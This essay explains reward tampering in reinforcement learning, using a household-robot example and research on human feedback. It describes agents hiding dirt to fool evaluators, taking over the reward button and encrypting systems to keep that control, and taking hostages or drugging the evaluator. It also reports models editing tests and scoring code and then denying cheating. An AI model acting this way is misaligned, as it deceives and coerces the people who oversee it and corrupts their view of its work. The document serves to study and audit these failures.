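# Reward given by a person instead of a program: what it does to an AI agent's incentives, and how threats, drugs and deception can corrupt it

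## Tracing what determines the reward, and why the agent's own sensors stop being a target

In reinforcement learning, an AI system, called the agent, learns to act in whatever way brings it the most reward, a number it receives as it works. The reward can come from a computer program or from a person. If it comes from a program, the agent may be able to raise it by tampering with the sensors that the program relies on. If it comes from a person, the agent may gain by deceiving, threatening or drugging that person.

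Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, begin their analysis of a training setup with a causal graph, which has a node for each relevant quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly affects another. In their introductory example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which prompts the security company to call. Arrows run from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. Switching the alarm on by hand will prompt the call but won't cause a burglary, because an action can change only what lies downstream of it in the graph. An agent that seeks reward can therefore gain only by changing things that lie downstream of its actions and upstream of its reward.

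Everitt and Hutter go through the graph node by node and ask whether each node can mislead, and whether the agent's actions can change it in a way the designer did not intend. A node that turns inputs into an output, such as a reward function, can mislead because the designer wrote the function wrongly, or because a function that works well on ordinary inputs fails on strange ones. A plain signal can also mislead without anyone tampering with it, as when a camera faces the wrong wall. The two questions should be kept separate because locking the camera's wiring does not correct where the camera points. Everitt and Hutter admit that the method assumes time steps, actions and observations are the same for the agent as for the designer, so the analysis could miss an agent that divides up the world differently.

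*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) later replaced their 2018 report with a more formal treatment. The newer paper has no chapter on a person who hands out each reward directly, so the older report is still the one to use for that arrangement. The newer paper adds a rule for reading incentives off a graph, which the older report's analysis was missing.

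### When a program pays

A designer can write a reward function, a program that turns observations into numbers, so that no person is needed once the agent is running. The intended route to reward begins with the agent's action, which changes the state of the world. The sensors pick up part of that state as an observation, and the program converts the observation into a reward. Everitt and Hutter let the agent and the reward function share one set of sensors.

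The program will fit the designer's wishes imperfectly even if nobody interferes with it. People do not fully know what they want, they cannot express in code everything they do know, and the code has access only to observations, not to the actual state of the world. The graph also contains three arrows that the designer does not want, which run from the agent's action directly to the observation, the reward function and the reward signal (the number the agent receives).

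Most of Everitt and Hutter's examples for the observation are hypothetical and deliberately simple. A surveillance agent rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras so they show no crime. A factory robot sticks coloured tape on its work in a pattern that makes the reward function classify the job as finished, much as researchers have altered stop signs to make self-driving cars misread them. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for seeing no dirt turns its sensors towards the clean part of the room. The method needs both questions because the vacuum cleaner does this without modifying anything.

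Suppose a robot has to keep a living room tidy. At the end of each day, a detector checks the image from the robot's camera and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no clutter and 0 if it finds some. The robot gets the room tidy on 70% of days, so its reward averages 0.70 a day. With a cloth over the lens, the detector never finds clutter, and the robot gets a reward of 1 every day even though nobody has tidied the room.

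Ring and Orseau generalize this trick in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they arrive. The agent supplies a program that transforms each observation from the world, and it receives the program's output. Suppose the agent gives probability P to the existence of a working box, and expects an average reward of r̄ from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth more than P × 1, because the agent can set a working box to deliver the maximum reward for ever. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that honest work earns full reward if no box exists. The agent therefore prefers the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For a robot that earns 0.70 by tidying, that is a probability of about 0.77. This threshold is an upper limit, since less generous assumptions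 about honest work would make the agent switch at a lower probability.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and they do not claim to prove all of them fully. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) restates the case for the reward-seeking agent, which gets a constant reward of 1 with the box and an average below 1 without it, and adds that the arguments are incomplete despite their formal presentation. Still, the main reasoning is hard to dispute, because an agent that can write its own reward can give itself the maximum, and honest work has to compete with that.

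Ring and Orseau also tried the box on agents with other aims. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box too, and so does an agent that wants to predict its next input, since it can feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge consistently declines, because the box would hide the information it seeks. More generally, an agent avoids the box when it has a use for the information from its sensors.

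AI models have since interfered with the programs that score them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. In tests of software development and AI research, models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. They could tell what users wanted, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it. Editing the scoring code acts on the reward function itself, one of the three places where Everitt and Hutter had drawn an unwanted arrow.

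Not every undeserved score comes from tampering, and the evidence often mixes tampering with other causes. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in coding tasks, found instances in all three proprietary coding agents it covered, even on problems with an unambiguous specification, and a downward trend over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. Reward hacking is a wider category than editing the tests, so those results give no rate for tampering. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, built an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model he tested still searched for it in the code repository's history and stored objects, and across the file system for newer source files or hidden tests. When a model copies an answer, the scorer still works as written but rewards the wrong thing, so this case belongs under the question about misleading. Everitt and colleagues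 draw the same line when they reserve "tampering" for influence on the reward process itself. A graph cannot settle whether any of these models was pursuing reward or had merely picked up habits that reward once reinforced.

### When a person pays

Now suppose a person, the evaluator, replaces the detector. The evaluator looks at the living room at the end of the day and presses a button on a remote control, thumbs up for a reward of 1 or thumbs down for 0. The robot's action affects the state of the room, which affects what the evaluator sees. The evaluator judges the room based on what they see and on their own preferences, and that judgement sets the reward signal.

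Everitt and Hutter write both arrangements as equations in the appendix to their report. Stripped of the terms for interference with the finished number, they are:

- programmed reward: rₜ = R(a₁o₁ … aₜoₜ)
- human reward: rₜ = H(oᴴ₁ … oᴴₜ, u)

Here r is the reward at step t, R the reward function, a the agent's actions and o the agent's observations. H is the evaluator, oᴴ the evaluator's observations and u the evaluator's true preferences. The formula for programmed reward includes o, but the formula for human reward does not. Everitt and Hutter also leave o out of their simplified graph for human reward.

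The nodes also have different outlines. The reward function has a solid outline because an agent may be able to read its source code. The evaluator and the evaluator's observations have dashed outlines because the agent cannot inspect either and has to learn from experience what earns a thumbs up.

The table puts the two questions to each node in both arrangements.

| Node | A program pays | A person pays |
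|---|---|---|
| Agent's own observation | Can mislead: a vacuum cleaner faces the clean part of the room. The agent can change it: a surveillance agent blacks out its cameras. | No direct effect on the reward. |
| Evaluator's observation | No such node. | Can mislead: a robot hand near an object looks as if it holds the object. The agent can change it: it plants flattering stories in the evaluator's news feed. |
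| What converts observation into reward | The reward function. Can mislead: it pays a racing boat for going in circles. The agent can change it: it writes its own software update. | The evaluator. Can mislead: the evaluator pays full reward under threat. The agent can change the evaluator: it supplies a drug that makes people approve of anything. |
| Reward signal | The agent can change it: it overwrites a variable in memory. | The agent can change it: it presses the reward button itself. |

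Only the racing boat and the robot hand come from real systems. The boat is from the video game CoastRunners, where an agent scored more points by circling past the same targets, and crashing into other boats, than by racing.

The right-hand column offers little reassurance, and Everitt and Hutter say that human reward offers more problems than solutions. Yet they credit it with removing two problems they had struggled to solve for programmed reward. There is no written reward function to get wrong, and they assert, without deriving it, that "the agent no longer has an incentive to corrupt its own observations".

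### Why a blinded robot earns less

The derivation uses the definition of incentive from the reward tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it receives. On a graph, this means that the agent can have reason to influence a node only if the node lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from one of its actions to a reward. Everitt and colleagues add that if every path from the node to the reward passes through at least one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the node is to make it more informative about something else.

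When a detector sets the reward, an arrow leads directly from the robot's camera image to the reward, so the robot can gain by changing what the image shows. When an evaluator sets the reward, the image affects what the robot does next, the robot's action affects the room, and the room affects what the evaluator sees before giving the reward. Every path from the camera to the reward now goes through the robot's own behaviour. The camera is therefore useful to the robot only as a source of information, and putting a cloth over the lens would give it less.

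The rule holds because a robot with a clear lens can copy whatever a robot with a cloth over its lens does, by ignoring the image and acting as if the cloth were there. The same goes for subtler distortions, since a robot with the true picture can work out the distorted one and act on that. So as long as the distortion has no other effect on the world, clear sight never earns less reward than distorted sight, and it usually earns more because the robot can also use what it sees. The argument fails for the detector because a robot that only acts as if its lens were covered doesn't get the reward for covering it.

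*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a fitness tracker. A system recommends how many calories a user should eat to improve their fitness. It cannot observe physical activity, so it relies on a step count. The system would gain from more physical activity, since activity improves fitness whatever the system recommends, and the paper calls this an incentive for direct control. The system would gain from a change to the step count only if it made the count more accurate. A firmware update that improves the tracker would therefore help, while an inflated count would lead to worse advice. The proof covers a single decision, and the reward tampering paper applies the same reasoning to agents that act repeatedly.

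In the living-room example, suppose the evaluator is good but fallible, and gives a thumbs up on 95% of tidy days and 5% of untidy ones. A robot that can see tidies the room on 70% of days, so its average daily reward is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68. A robot that has covered its own camera tidies the room on, say, 20% of days, so its average is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23. Covering the camera with a cloth raised the robot's average reward from 0.70 to 1.00 under the detector, but now lowers it by 0.45.

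How much reward the robot loses by covering its camera depends on the evaluator and the task. Let p be the chance of a thumbs up on a tidy day, q the chance on an untidy day, and T the share of days on which the robot succeeds. The average reward is q + (p − q)T. If covering the camera lowers T, it also lowers the reward whenever p is larger than q, meaning that the evaluator is at all more likely to approve of a tidy room than an untidy one. The loss can be small. With a careless evaluator who approves of 60% of tidy days and 40% of untidy ones, covering the camera lowers the reward by only 0.10 a day. The robot loses nothing if the evaluator presses buttons at random, or if it can do the task just as well blind. In those two cases it has no incentive either to cover the camera or to keep the lens clear.

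The robot still has a reason to change its sensors, but now the reason is to get better information. It can gain from a cleaner lens, a second camera, or a microphone in the next room. People will often welcome such improvements, but Everitt and colleagues warn that agents that learn a user's preferences can also seek information in harmful ways, such as forcibly interrogating the user.

They also caution that a graph can establish that an incentive is absent but never that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The claim about the agent's own sensors is that an incentive is absent, so a graph can establish it, but only if the graph is correct. Leaving out an arrow can make an incentive seem absent when it isn't.

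### Where the incentive comes back

Some ordinary design choices restore the missing arrow. Suppose the evaluator is away from home and judges the room through the robot's own camera. The image now affects the evaluator directly, and taping a photograph of a tidy room over the lens earns a reward of 0.95 a day, compared with 0.68 for honest work. A black image, which fooled the detector, would presumably make the evaluator suspicious. A program that reads the agent's observations also restores the arrow, even if it is a reward model, which learns from people's judgements and then supplies the reward in their place. The reward again depends on the agent's sensors.

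Whether an agent has a reason to corrupt its own sensors can also depend on how the reward reaches it. In Ring and Orseau's model, the reward is one component of the agent's observation, alongside everything else it perceives. An agent with a delusion box can therefore replace the reward with a 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau note that, unlike a person on drugs, this agent keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world. A household robot with such a box would have no reason to blind itself, so the statement about its own sensors would still be literally true, but the evaluator's button would no longer affect the reward it receives. If the box could only replace the whole observation or none of it, the robot would have to choose between a true view of the room with a reward of 0.68 and a recording with a reward of 1.00. It would choose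 the recording for the higher reward and lose its sight as a side effect.

Separating the channels also has a drawback. When the agent and the reward function share sensors, as in the programmed arrangement, the agent may hesitate to corrupt them because it needs them to navigate. Everitt and colleagues, who trace this point to Ring and Orseau, note that the restraint disappears when the reward function has its own sensors, so the net incentive to tamper with those sensors grows. Even with shared sensors, the restraint is sometimes weak. In one of their examples, an agent collects diamonds in a small grid, sees only four squares at a time, and earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own lens, and it does best by filling all four squares with them and then walking to the goal, after which it has nothing left to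 look for.

By the same logic, when an evaluator uses her own eyes, the agent has no reason to corrupt its own sensors, but it can corrupt what she sees without impairing them. A robot that drapes a cloth over its camera can no longer find the toys on the floor, whereas one that piles the toys behind the sofa, where the evaluator does not look, still knows where they are.

### Taking the reward signal

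The reward signal is a target in both graphs, because an arrow runs to it directly from the agent's action. The agent can overwrite the number whether a program or a person produced it. Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot with its reward button on its head, which learns to press the button by banging its head against a wall. They also describe an automated system administrator that notices a near-perfect correlation between its reward and a variable in the computer's memory. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then begins to encrypt the system with its own key so that nobody can lower the variable again. The nearest real precedent they offer is a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats kept pressing the lever that delivered the current, even forgetting to eat and sleep.

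The living-room robot would get an average reward of 1.00 a day from a seized button, against 0.68 from honest work. Whether seizure is better overall depends on how much effort it takes and how far ahead the robot counts rewards. Suppose the robot needs ten days to get at the button and earns nothing during that time. Over N days, seizure brings N − 10 and honest work brings 0.68N, so seizure comes out ahead once N passes 31. The robot therefore keeps tidying if it looks thirty days ahead, but goes for the button if it looks forty days ahead. A better cleaner has less to gain. A robot that tidied the room every day would earn 0.95 a day, and seizure would come out ahead only over more than 200 days. Good work for a reliable evaluator means the robot must look further ahead before seizure is better, but it doesn't remove the incentive, because honest work averages less than 1 a day as long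 as the evaluator sometimes withholds a deserved reward.

As the administrator's encryption suggests, once an agent controls its own reward, the main thing it can still lose is that control. Ring and Orseau examined a simplified case in which the world can rewrite the agent's program, which is always either the original or a substitute that earns no reward. In this case, the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau argue, but do not prove, that the lesson applies more generally.

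Everitt and Hutter support this with two theorems, Theorem 19 for programmed reward and Theorem 21 for human reward. Under both, any history in which every reward equals 1 is optimal for a reward-maximising agent, whatever corruption occurred. The proof takes one line. The agent ranks histories by the discounted sum γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. No reward can exceed 1, so a history of nothing but 1s has the highest possible sum. The sum depends only on the rewards, so the state of the room, the state of the evaluator and how the 1s came about don't affect the ranking.

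Punishing the agent for corruption may not prevent it, because a punishment affects the agent only by lowering its reward, and an agent that controls its reward can avoid that. Theorem 19 holds even if the original reward function assigns low reward to tampering, because an agent with enough power can replace that function with a lenient one. Theorem 21 holds whether or not the evaluator initially punishes corruption.

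In their commentary on Theorem 21, Everitt and Hutter say that it shows an incentive to use every type of corruption on their list, including corruption of the agent's own observations. This contradicts their main text, where they say that human reward removes precisely that incentive. The theorem does not support the commentary, because it ranks histories once they have happened and does not show which actions make a history of 1s more likely. Covering the camera makes such a history less likely, as long as a fair evaluator holds the button. The theorem does establish that a history otherwise full of reward ranks no lower because the camera was covered.

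So the lack of an incentive to damage a sensor doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave it intact. Suppose the receiver for the evaluator's remote control sits behind the robot's camera, and the robot can reach it only by tearing the camera out. Being blind lowers the robot's reward by 0.45 a day while the evaluator still sets it. But once the robot controls the receiver, it gets 1.00 a day even though it can't see.

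## When an honest evaluator is wrong

An evaluator who keeps control of the reward button, faces no threat and judges by her own standards can still give the wrong reward. The error can come from how she turns her judgement into a number or from what she has seen.

The experiments below on how people give rewards date from 2006 to 2019, and in most of them ordinary people trained small simulated agents. Current agents are far more capable, but the results are mainly about people's behavior, which has presumably changed less.

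### What people mean by a reward

A reinforcement learner treats a reward as feedback on what it has just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use rewards that way. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake in a game called Sophie's Kitchen. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players could only send the robot a number between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse. They could attach the number to an object by clicking on it, but this did not affect the learning algorithm, which treated every number as a reward for the whole situation. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could finish by itself at the end.

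The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 players also used them to suggest what the robot should do next. They rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf while the robot stood facing it. The recipe doesn't require an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that players meant the reward as "use this next". Many players confirmed in interviews that they had tried to guide the robot. Eight players sent fewer than half of their object messages about the object the robot had last used.

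The living-room robot would misread a message like that. If the evaluator presses thumbs up as the robot rolls towards the toy box, meaning that it should open the box, the robot learns that rolling towards the box is worth 1. A learner can still succeed in a small task despite some misreadings, since only one player failed to teach the robot to bake. But it learns better if it can use the hints. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the simulated robot so that it could take guidance, and its learning improved significantly on several measures in a second user study.

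People also judge an action against what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved this way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings for its first step.

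People whose dog had been bad gave that step an average of +9.8 on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). People whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3, and people whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. The positive average barely reached statistical significance, but the gap between the bad dogs and the other two groups was clear. People rewarded or punished the same step depending on whether it was an improvement on the dog's earlier behavior.

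MacGlashan and colleagues consider this good teaching. They compare it to the advantage in reinforcement learning, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and V is the value of behaving there as the learner usually does. The advantage is large when a poor learner does something sensible, and it shrinks to zero once the learner does the sensible thing every time. A trainer who rewards this way can stop watching once the task is going well. The researchers built an algorithm that treats people's feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours.

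The same feedback causes problems when an agent tries to maximize the total it receives over time. A robot that has kept the room tidy for a month gets little praise for another tidy day, whereas a robot that lets the room get messy and then cleans it up gets praised for recovering. The robot gains from the relapse if the evaluator's praise for the recovery outweighs her displeasure at the decline, and people tend to be freer with praise.

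### Why a reward loop forms

In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of the average player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on negative messages because it seemed to ignore them. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that 45 of 46 people who had trained agents in two other tasks also gave more positive than negative reward, and the other person gave equal amounts. Eight people whose agents played Tetris very badly still gave them more reward than punishment.

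Generous rewards cause trouble when an agent can repeat the action that earns them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe an owner who wants her dog to walk along a garden path and into the house, and gives it a biscuit for each step in that direction. The dog will soon be indoors if it takes each biscuit as a sign that the step was right. But if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will keep stepping back and walking forwards again for as long as she rewards it, because the biscuits stop when it goes indoors.

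Suppose a step forwards earns 1, a step back earns 0, and going through the door earns g and ends the session. γ is again the discount on later rewards, applied here once per step. At the door, the dog can go in and collect g, or it can step back and forth for ever, which is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99, that sum is about 50, so the owner would have to give the dog about 50 biscuits at the door to get it inside. Knox and Stone get roughly the same figure for any loop that averages half a point of reward per step.

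If the door earns 1 like any other step, looping earns more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62. The remote control in the living-room example can only give a reward of 1 or 0, so an evaluator who used it couldn't give a larger reward for finishing or punish a step backwards. Her only remedy is to stop rewarding the steps in between.

Knox and Stone tested the idea with rewards that 19 people had given in a standard exercise, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a model to each person's rewards, then had an agent learn from each model at various values of γ. All 19 models led to the worst possible score at γ = 1, where distant rewards count in full, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. That score means the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. Even so, with every model, the agent collected more predicted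 reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, where only the next reward counts. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were going round in circuits.

Those 19 people had trained an agent that maximized only the next reward, so they had never seen it circle and had no reason to adjust their feedback. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 more people train an agent live in a small maze, each with γ set to one of five values. Some trainers adapted, and one wrote afterwards that only the punishment key had worked. Success still fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one loop that gave the agent a net positive reward.

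Knox and Stone attribute the loops to people's tendency to praise, but Ho and colleagues found loops even without that tendency. In their first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single steps, every one by a different dog, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings averaged −0.03, yet 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop that gave a net reward. This is possible because punishments for steps outside a loop don't reduce the total reward within it. Sixteen people rewarded more or less any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction, so their dogs could have earned treats by pacing back and forth.

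The loops also persisted when people trained a learner that exploited them. Ho and colleagues had 180 people train simulated dogs over ten "game days", with a bonus that depended on how well the dog did afterwards. Some dogs treated each reward as a hint about which action was right, and people taught them the whole task. Other dogs maximised reward. They learned to stay on the path, but people could not teach them to finish the task by going indoors. A simulated teacher that gave a large reward for going indoors, and punished trampling the garden or walking backwards, succeeded with every kind of dog, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

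Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. On that reading, each press of the button correctly tells the agent that a step was right, and the agent makes the mistake when it adds the presses up. The room stays untidy whether the evaluator or the agent is mistaken, but the difference matters for deciding what to repair.

One repair is to shorten the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts rewards. At γ = 0 the dog considers only the immediate reward, so it always steps forwards, because a step back earns nothing. But the owner must then teach every step, because the dog cannot learn the goal and find another route when the usual one is blocked.

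The other fix is to let the agent continue after it reaches the goal and keep earning reward, as Knox and Stone (2014) did in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In simple tasks this reduced the looping problem and sometimes removed it, even for agents with long horizons. The problem came back when the agent updated its estimates mainly for situations close to its current one, a restriction Knox and Stone added with more complex real-world tasks in mind.

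The living-room robot already has this protection, as long as the evaluator looks once a day, judges the finished room and comes back the next day. She would lose it by rewarding the robot while it works. For example, if she gives a thumbs up for every toy that goes into the box, the robot can earn more by taking toys out and putting them back.

### What the evaluator cannot see

An honest, careful evaluator can still reward the wrong behavior if she misunderstands what is happening. Everitt and Hutter cite a case from 2017 in which people were training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Without tampering with anything, the system learned to place the hand so that a non-expert would think it was holding the object. On a flat screen, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it, so the evaluators rewarded what looked like a grasp.

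In the accompanying hypothetical example, an agent hacks the evaluator's Facebook feed and adds stories about how much good it has done. A second camera angle would have exposed the hand, but it would not help with the news feed, because the agent changes the information before it reaches her.

Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that some people would see no harm in a false picture that makes the evaluator happy. They answer by citing Robert Nozick's experience machine, a 1974 thought experiment about a device that could give its user any experience they wanted. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to do and have certain things, not just feel as if they did. Similarly, an evaluator who wants a tidy room doesn't get what she wants if she only believes the room is tidy.

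Now suppose the living-room robot hides the dirt instead of tidying. The room looks tidy to the evaluator on 80% of days. She still presses thumbs up on 95% of tidy-looking days and 5% of the others, so the robot's average reward is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77, compared with 0.68 when it tidied. The robot gains 0.09 a day on average, while the share of days on which the room is really tidy drops from 70% to zero.

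More generally, let p and q be her chances of approving a tidy-looking and an untidy-looking room, T the honest robot's success rate, and F the share of days on which hiding fools her. Hiding earns (p − q)(F − T) more reward per day, on average, than honest work. As long as p is larger than q, hiding earns more whenever F is larger than T, and the evaluator's accuracy with the button affects only the size of the gain. The careless evaluator, who approves 60% of tidy-looking rooms and 40% of untidy-looking ones, would give the hiding robot only 0.02 extra a day, compared with 0.09 from the more reliable evaluator. Training her to press the right button more consistently therefore increases what the robot gains by deceiving her.

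The robot can also combine the two methods, tidying when it is able to and hiding the dirt on the other 30% of days. If hiding still works four times out of five, the room looks tidy on 70% + 24% = 94% of days, and the average reward rises to 0.90. With these numbers, even a hiding place that worked one time in ten would be worth using, because when the trick fails, the evaluator gives the thumbs down that the robot would expect anyway.

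This robot leaves the room no dirtier than the honest one, so the harm is easy to miss. But it has much less to gain from getting better at its job. One more tidy day is worth 0.90 to the honest robot, because it turns a likely thumbs down into a likely thumbs up. It is worth only 0.18 to the robot with the hiding place, which would have fooled the evaluator four times out of five anyway.

### Inflating the work and showing it off

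*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The paper assumes that these people see only part of what happens, form a belief about the rest, and judge by that belief. Earlier analyses had assumed that they see everything. The paper defines two failures. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its performance look better than it is. In overjustification, it does too much to make a good impression, which leaves the person worse off.

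An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. The evaluator wants the robot to wash the dishes and sweep under the sofa, and each job is worth 1 to her. She can see the dishes but not the floor. Without other evidence, she assumes a 50% chance that the robot has swept. If she sees a broom by the sofa, she puts the chance at 90%. She dislikes interruptions, and each one is worth −0.3 to her.

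| What the robot does | What it is really worth to the evaluator | What the evaluator believes it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Washes up and sweeps, without drawing attention to it | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Washes up and sweeps, then interrupts her to show her the floor | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Washes up, doesn't sweep, and leaves the broom by the sofa | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Leaving the broom out is deceptive inflation, and the guided tour of the floor is overjustification. The evaluator reasoned sensibly from what she saw, but her ranking is the reverse of the true one. The tour leaves her with an accurate belief, so checking only for false beliefs would not reveal that it wasted her evening.

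People are not perfectly consistent, so Lang and colleagues use a standard model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the evaluator prefers option A to option B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(A − B))). Here A and B are the values she believes the options have, and β is her sensitivity to the difference. With β = 5, she would prefer the broom trick to the quiet, complete job about 88% of the time. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on such judgements must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

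They also find that if a designer knew exactly what the evaluator had been unable to see and corrected for it, the feedback would sometimes determine the evaluator's values completely, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any ranking. In other realistic cases, several sets of values would fit the feedback equally well, and more of the same feedback would not show which set is right.

### When hiding something helps

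An agent can hide something without cheating. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistance games, models in which an assistant works towards a person's own goals and each may see only part of the situation. It defines an observation-interfering action as one that leaves the person with a less informative view of the world than another available action would have. Pushing dirt behind the sofa meets the definition, because the evaluator would have learned more if the agent had left it on the carpet.

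A robot may also hide information from an evaluator to help her. Suppose two takeaway menus hang on the fridge, and the robot knows that one of the restaurants has closed for the night. The evaluator is about to pick one at random and drive there. If the robot takes down the closed restaurant's menu, she has less information about her options but is sure to get dinner. The robot hides the menu because it knows something she doesn't and has no better way to tell her. If it could speak, it would do better to leave both menus up and tell her which restaurant is closed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* therefore examines what changes when one side has no private information, and when the two can communicate directly.

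The definition of interference covers only the information that reaches the person, not why the assistant acted or who benefits. An auditor can therefore use a record of interfering actions to decide what to investigate. To tell harmful interference from harmless, the auditor also has to ask whether the evaluator would have given the same reward with the missing information.

### Convincing and correct

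An error that the reader doesn't catch is a language model's equivalent of dirt behind the sofa. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared two rewards for models that answered questions and wrote programs. The first was the imperfect reward used in ordinary training from human feedback. A model earned the second only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test.

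When the models were rewarded for being correct, they were correct more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering model had no incentive to explain its answers well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators reported being unsure. The paper concludes that the imperfect training reward had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong, and that rewarding correctness had fewer such side effects.

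The comparison supports blaming the reward, because that is what the researchers changed. It also shows that a person who can't check an answer may give too little reward for a correct one as well as too much for a wrong one. A system that depends on her approval then has reason to improve its presentation even when its answer is right, much like the robot that interrupts the evaluator to show her the floor. These results are about models from 2024 and don't measure how often current models mislead people.

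### How an auditor would notice

When the living-room robot starts hiding dirt on its bad days, its average reward rises from 0.68 to 0.90. An auditor who saw only the reward record would wrongly conclude that the robot had become better at tidying.

To find out, the auditor has to compare the rewards with the results of a later, more thorough inspection. She could pick ten thumbs-up days at random and, on each, look behind the sofa before anyone moves anything. With the honest robot, about 2% of thumbs-up days are untidy, because the evaluator sometimes presses the wrong button. With the robot that hides dirt on its bad days, about 26% are. If the auditor accuses a robot when she finds two or more untidy days among the ten, she will wrongly accuse the honest robot about 2% of the time and catch the one that hides dirt about 77% of the time. More inspections would improve both figures.

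The auditor has to inspect places the evaluator doesn't look, on days the robot can't predict. If the result affects the reward, the robot also gains a reason to fool the auditor. Tests the model has never seen can serve as the inspection for a program, and a reliable answer key can serve for a factual question. The method fails for work that nobody can check even afterwards.

To find a reward loop, the auditor should search the log for sequences that bring the robot back to where it started and add up the reward along each one. If the total is positive, a robot with a long horizon could collect it again and again. Checking only the steps that earned a thumbs up won't expose the loop, since each of those steps may be good. To test whether the evaluator is rewarding improvement, the auditor can borrow the design that MacGlashan and colleagues used with their dogs. She shows the evaluator the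 same recording of a day's work twice, once after a run of bad days and once after a run of good ones, and compares the two rewards.

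## Threats: when the evaluator knows the right reward and pays another

An evaluator who has found the dirt behind the sofa may still press thumbs up if she fears what the robot will do otherwise. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a household robot whose owner rewards it by remote control. The remote works only with her fingerprint, and the rewards travel over an encrypted channel. The robot gets around these protections by taking her vinyl records hostage. It threatens to break one whenever she gives less than the maximum reward. It also breaks records if anyone comes too close or if its charging outlet loses power.

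The lock and the encryption ensure that every reward comes from the evaluator, but she may still give a reward she doesn't think the robot deserves. She sees correctly that the room is untidy and still wants it tidy. She presses thumbs up because doing so now also saves a record, which matters more to her than grading the room accurately. Everitt and Hutter therefore classify the case as a person's inability to give the correct reward, separately from drugs, which change the evaluator herself. In their terms, a person is a misspecified reward function for her own preferences, much like the program that rewarded the racing boat for going in circles.

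A threat can even influence the reward through the causal path the designer intended. The robot changes the state of the world, the evaluator sees the change, and she responds according to her preferences, so an analyst who looked only for tampering with her eyes, her mind or the button would miss the threat.

Hutter (2003) had already remarked, in the closing discussion of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, that a clever enough agent might get more reward by threatening the people who teach it, or by manipulating them psychologically. The paper presents AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises its expected reward in an unknown environment. Hutter calls such manipulation and threats a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them.

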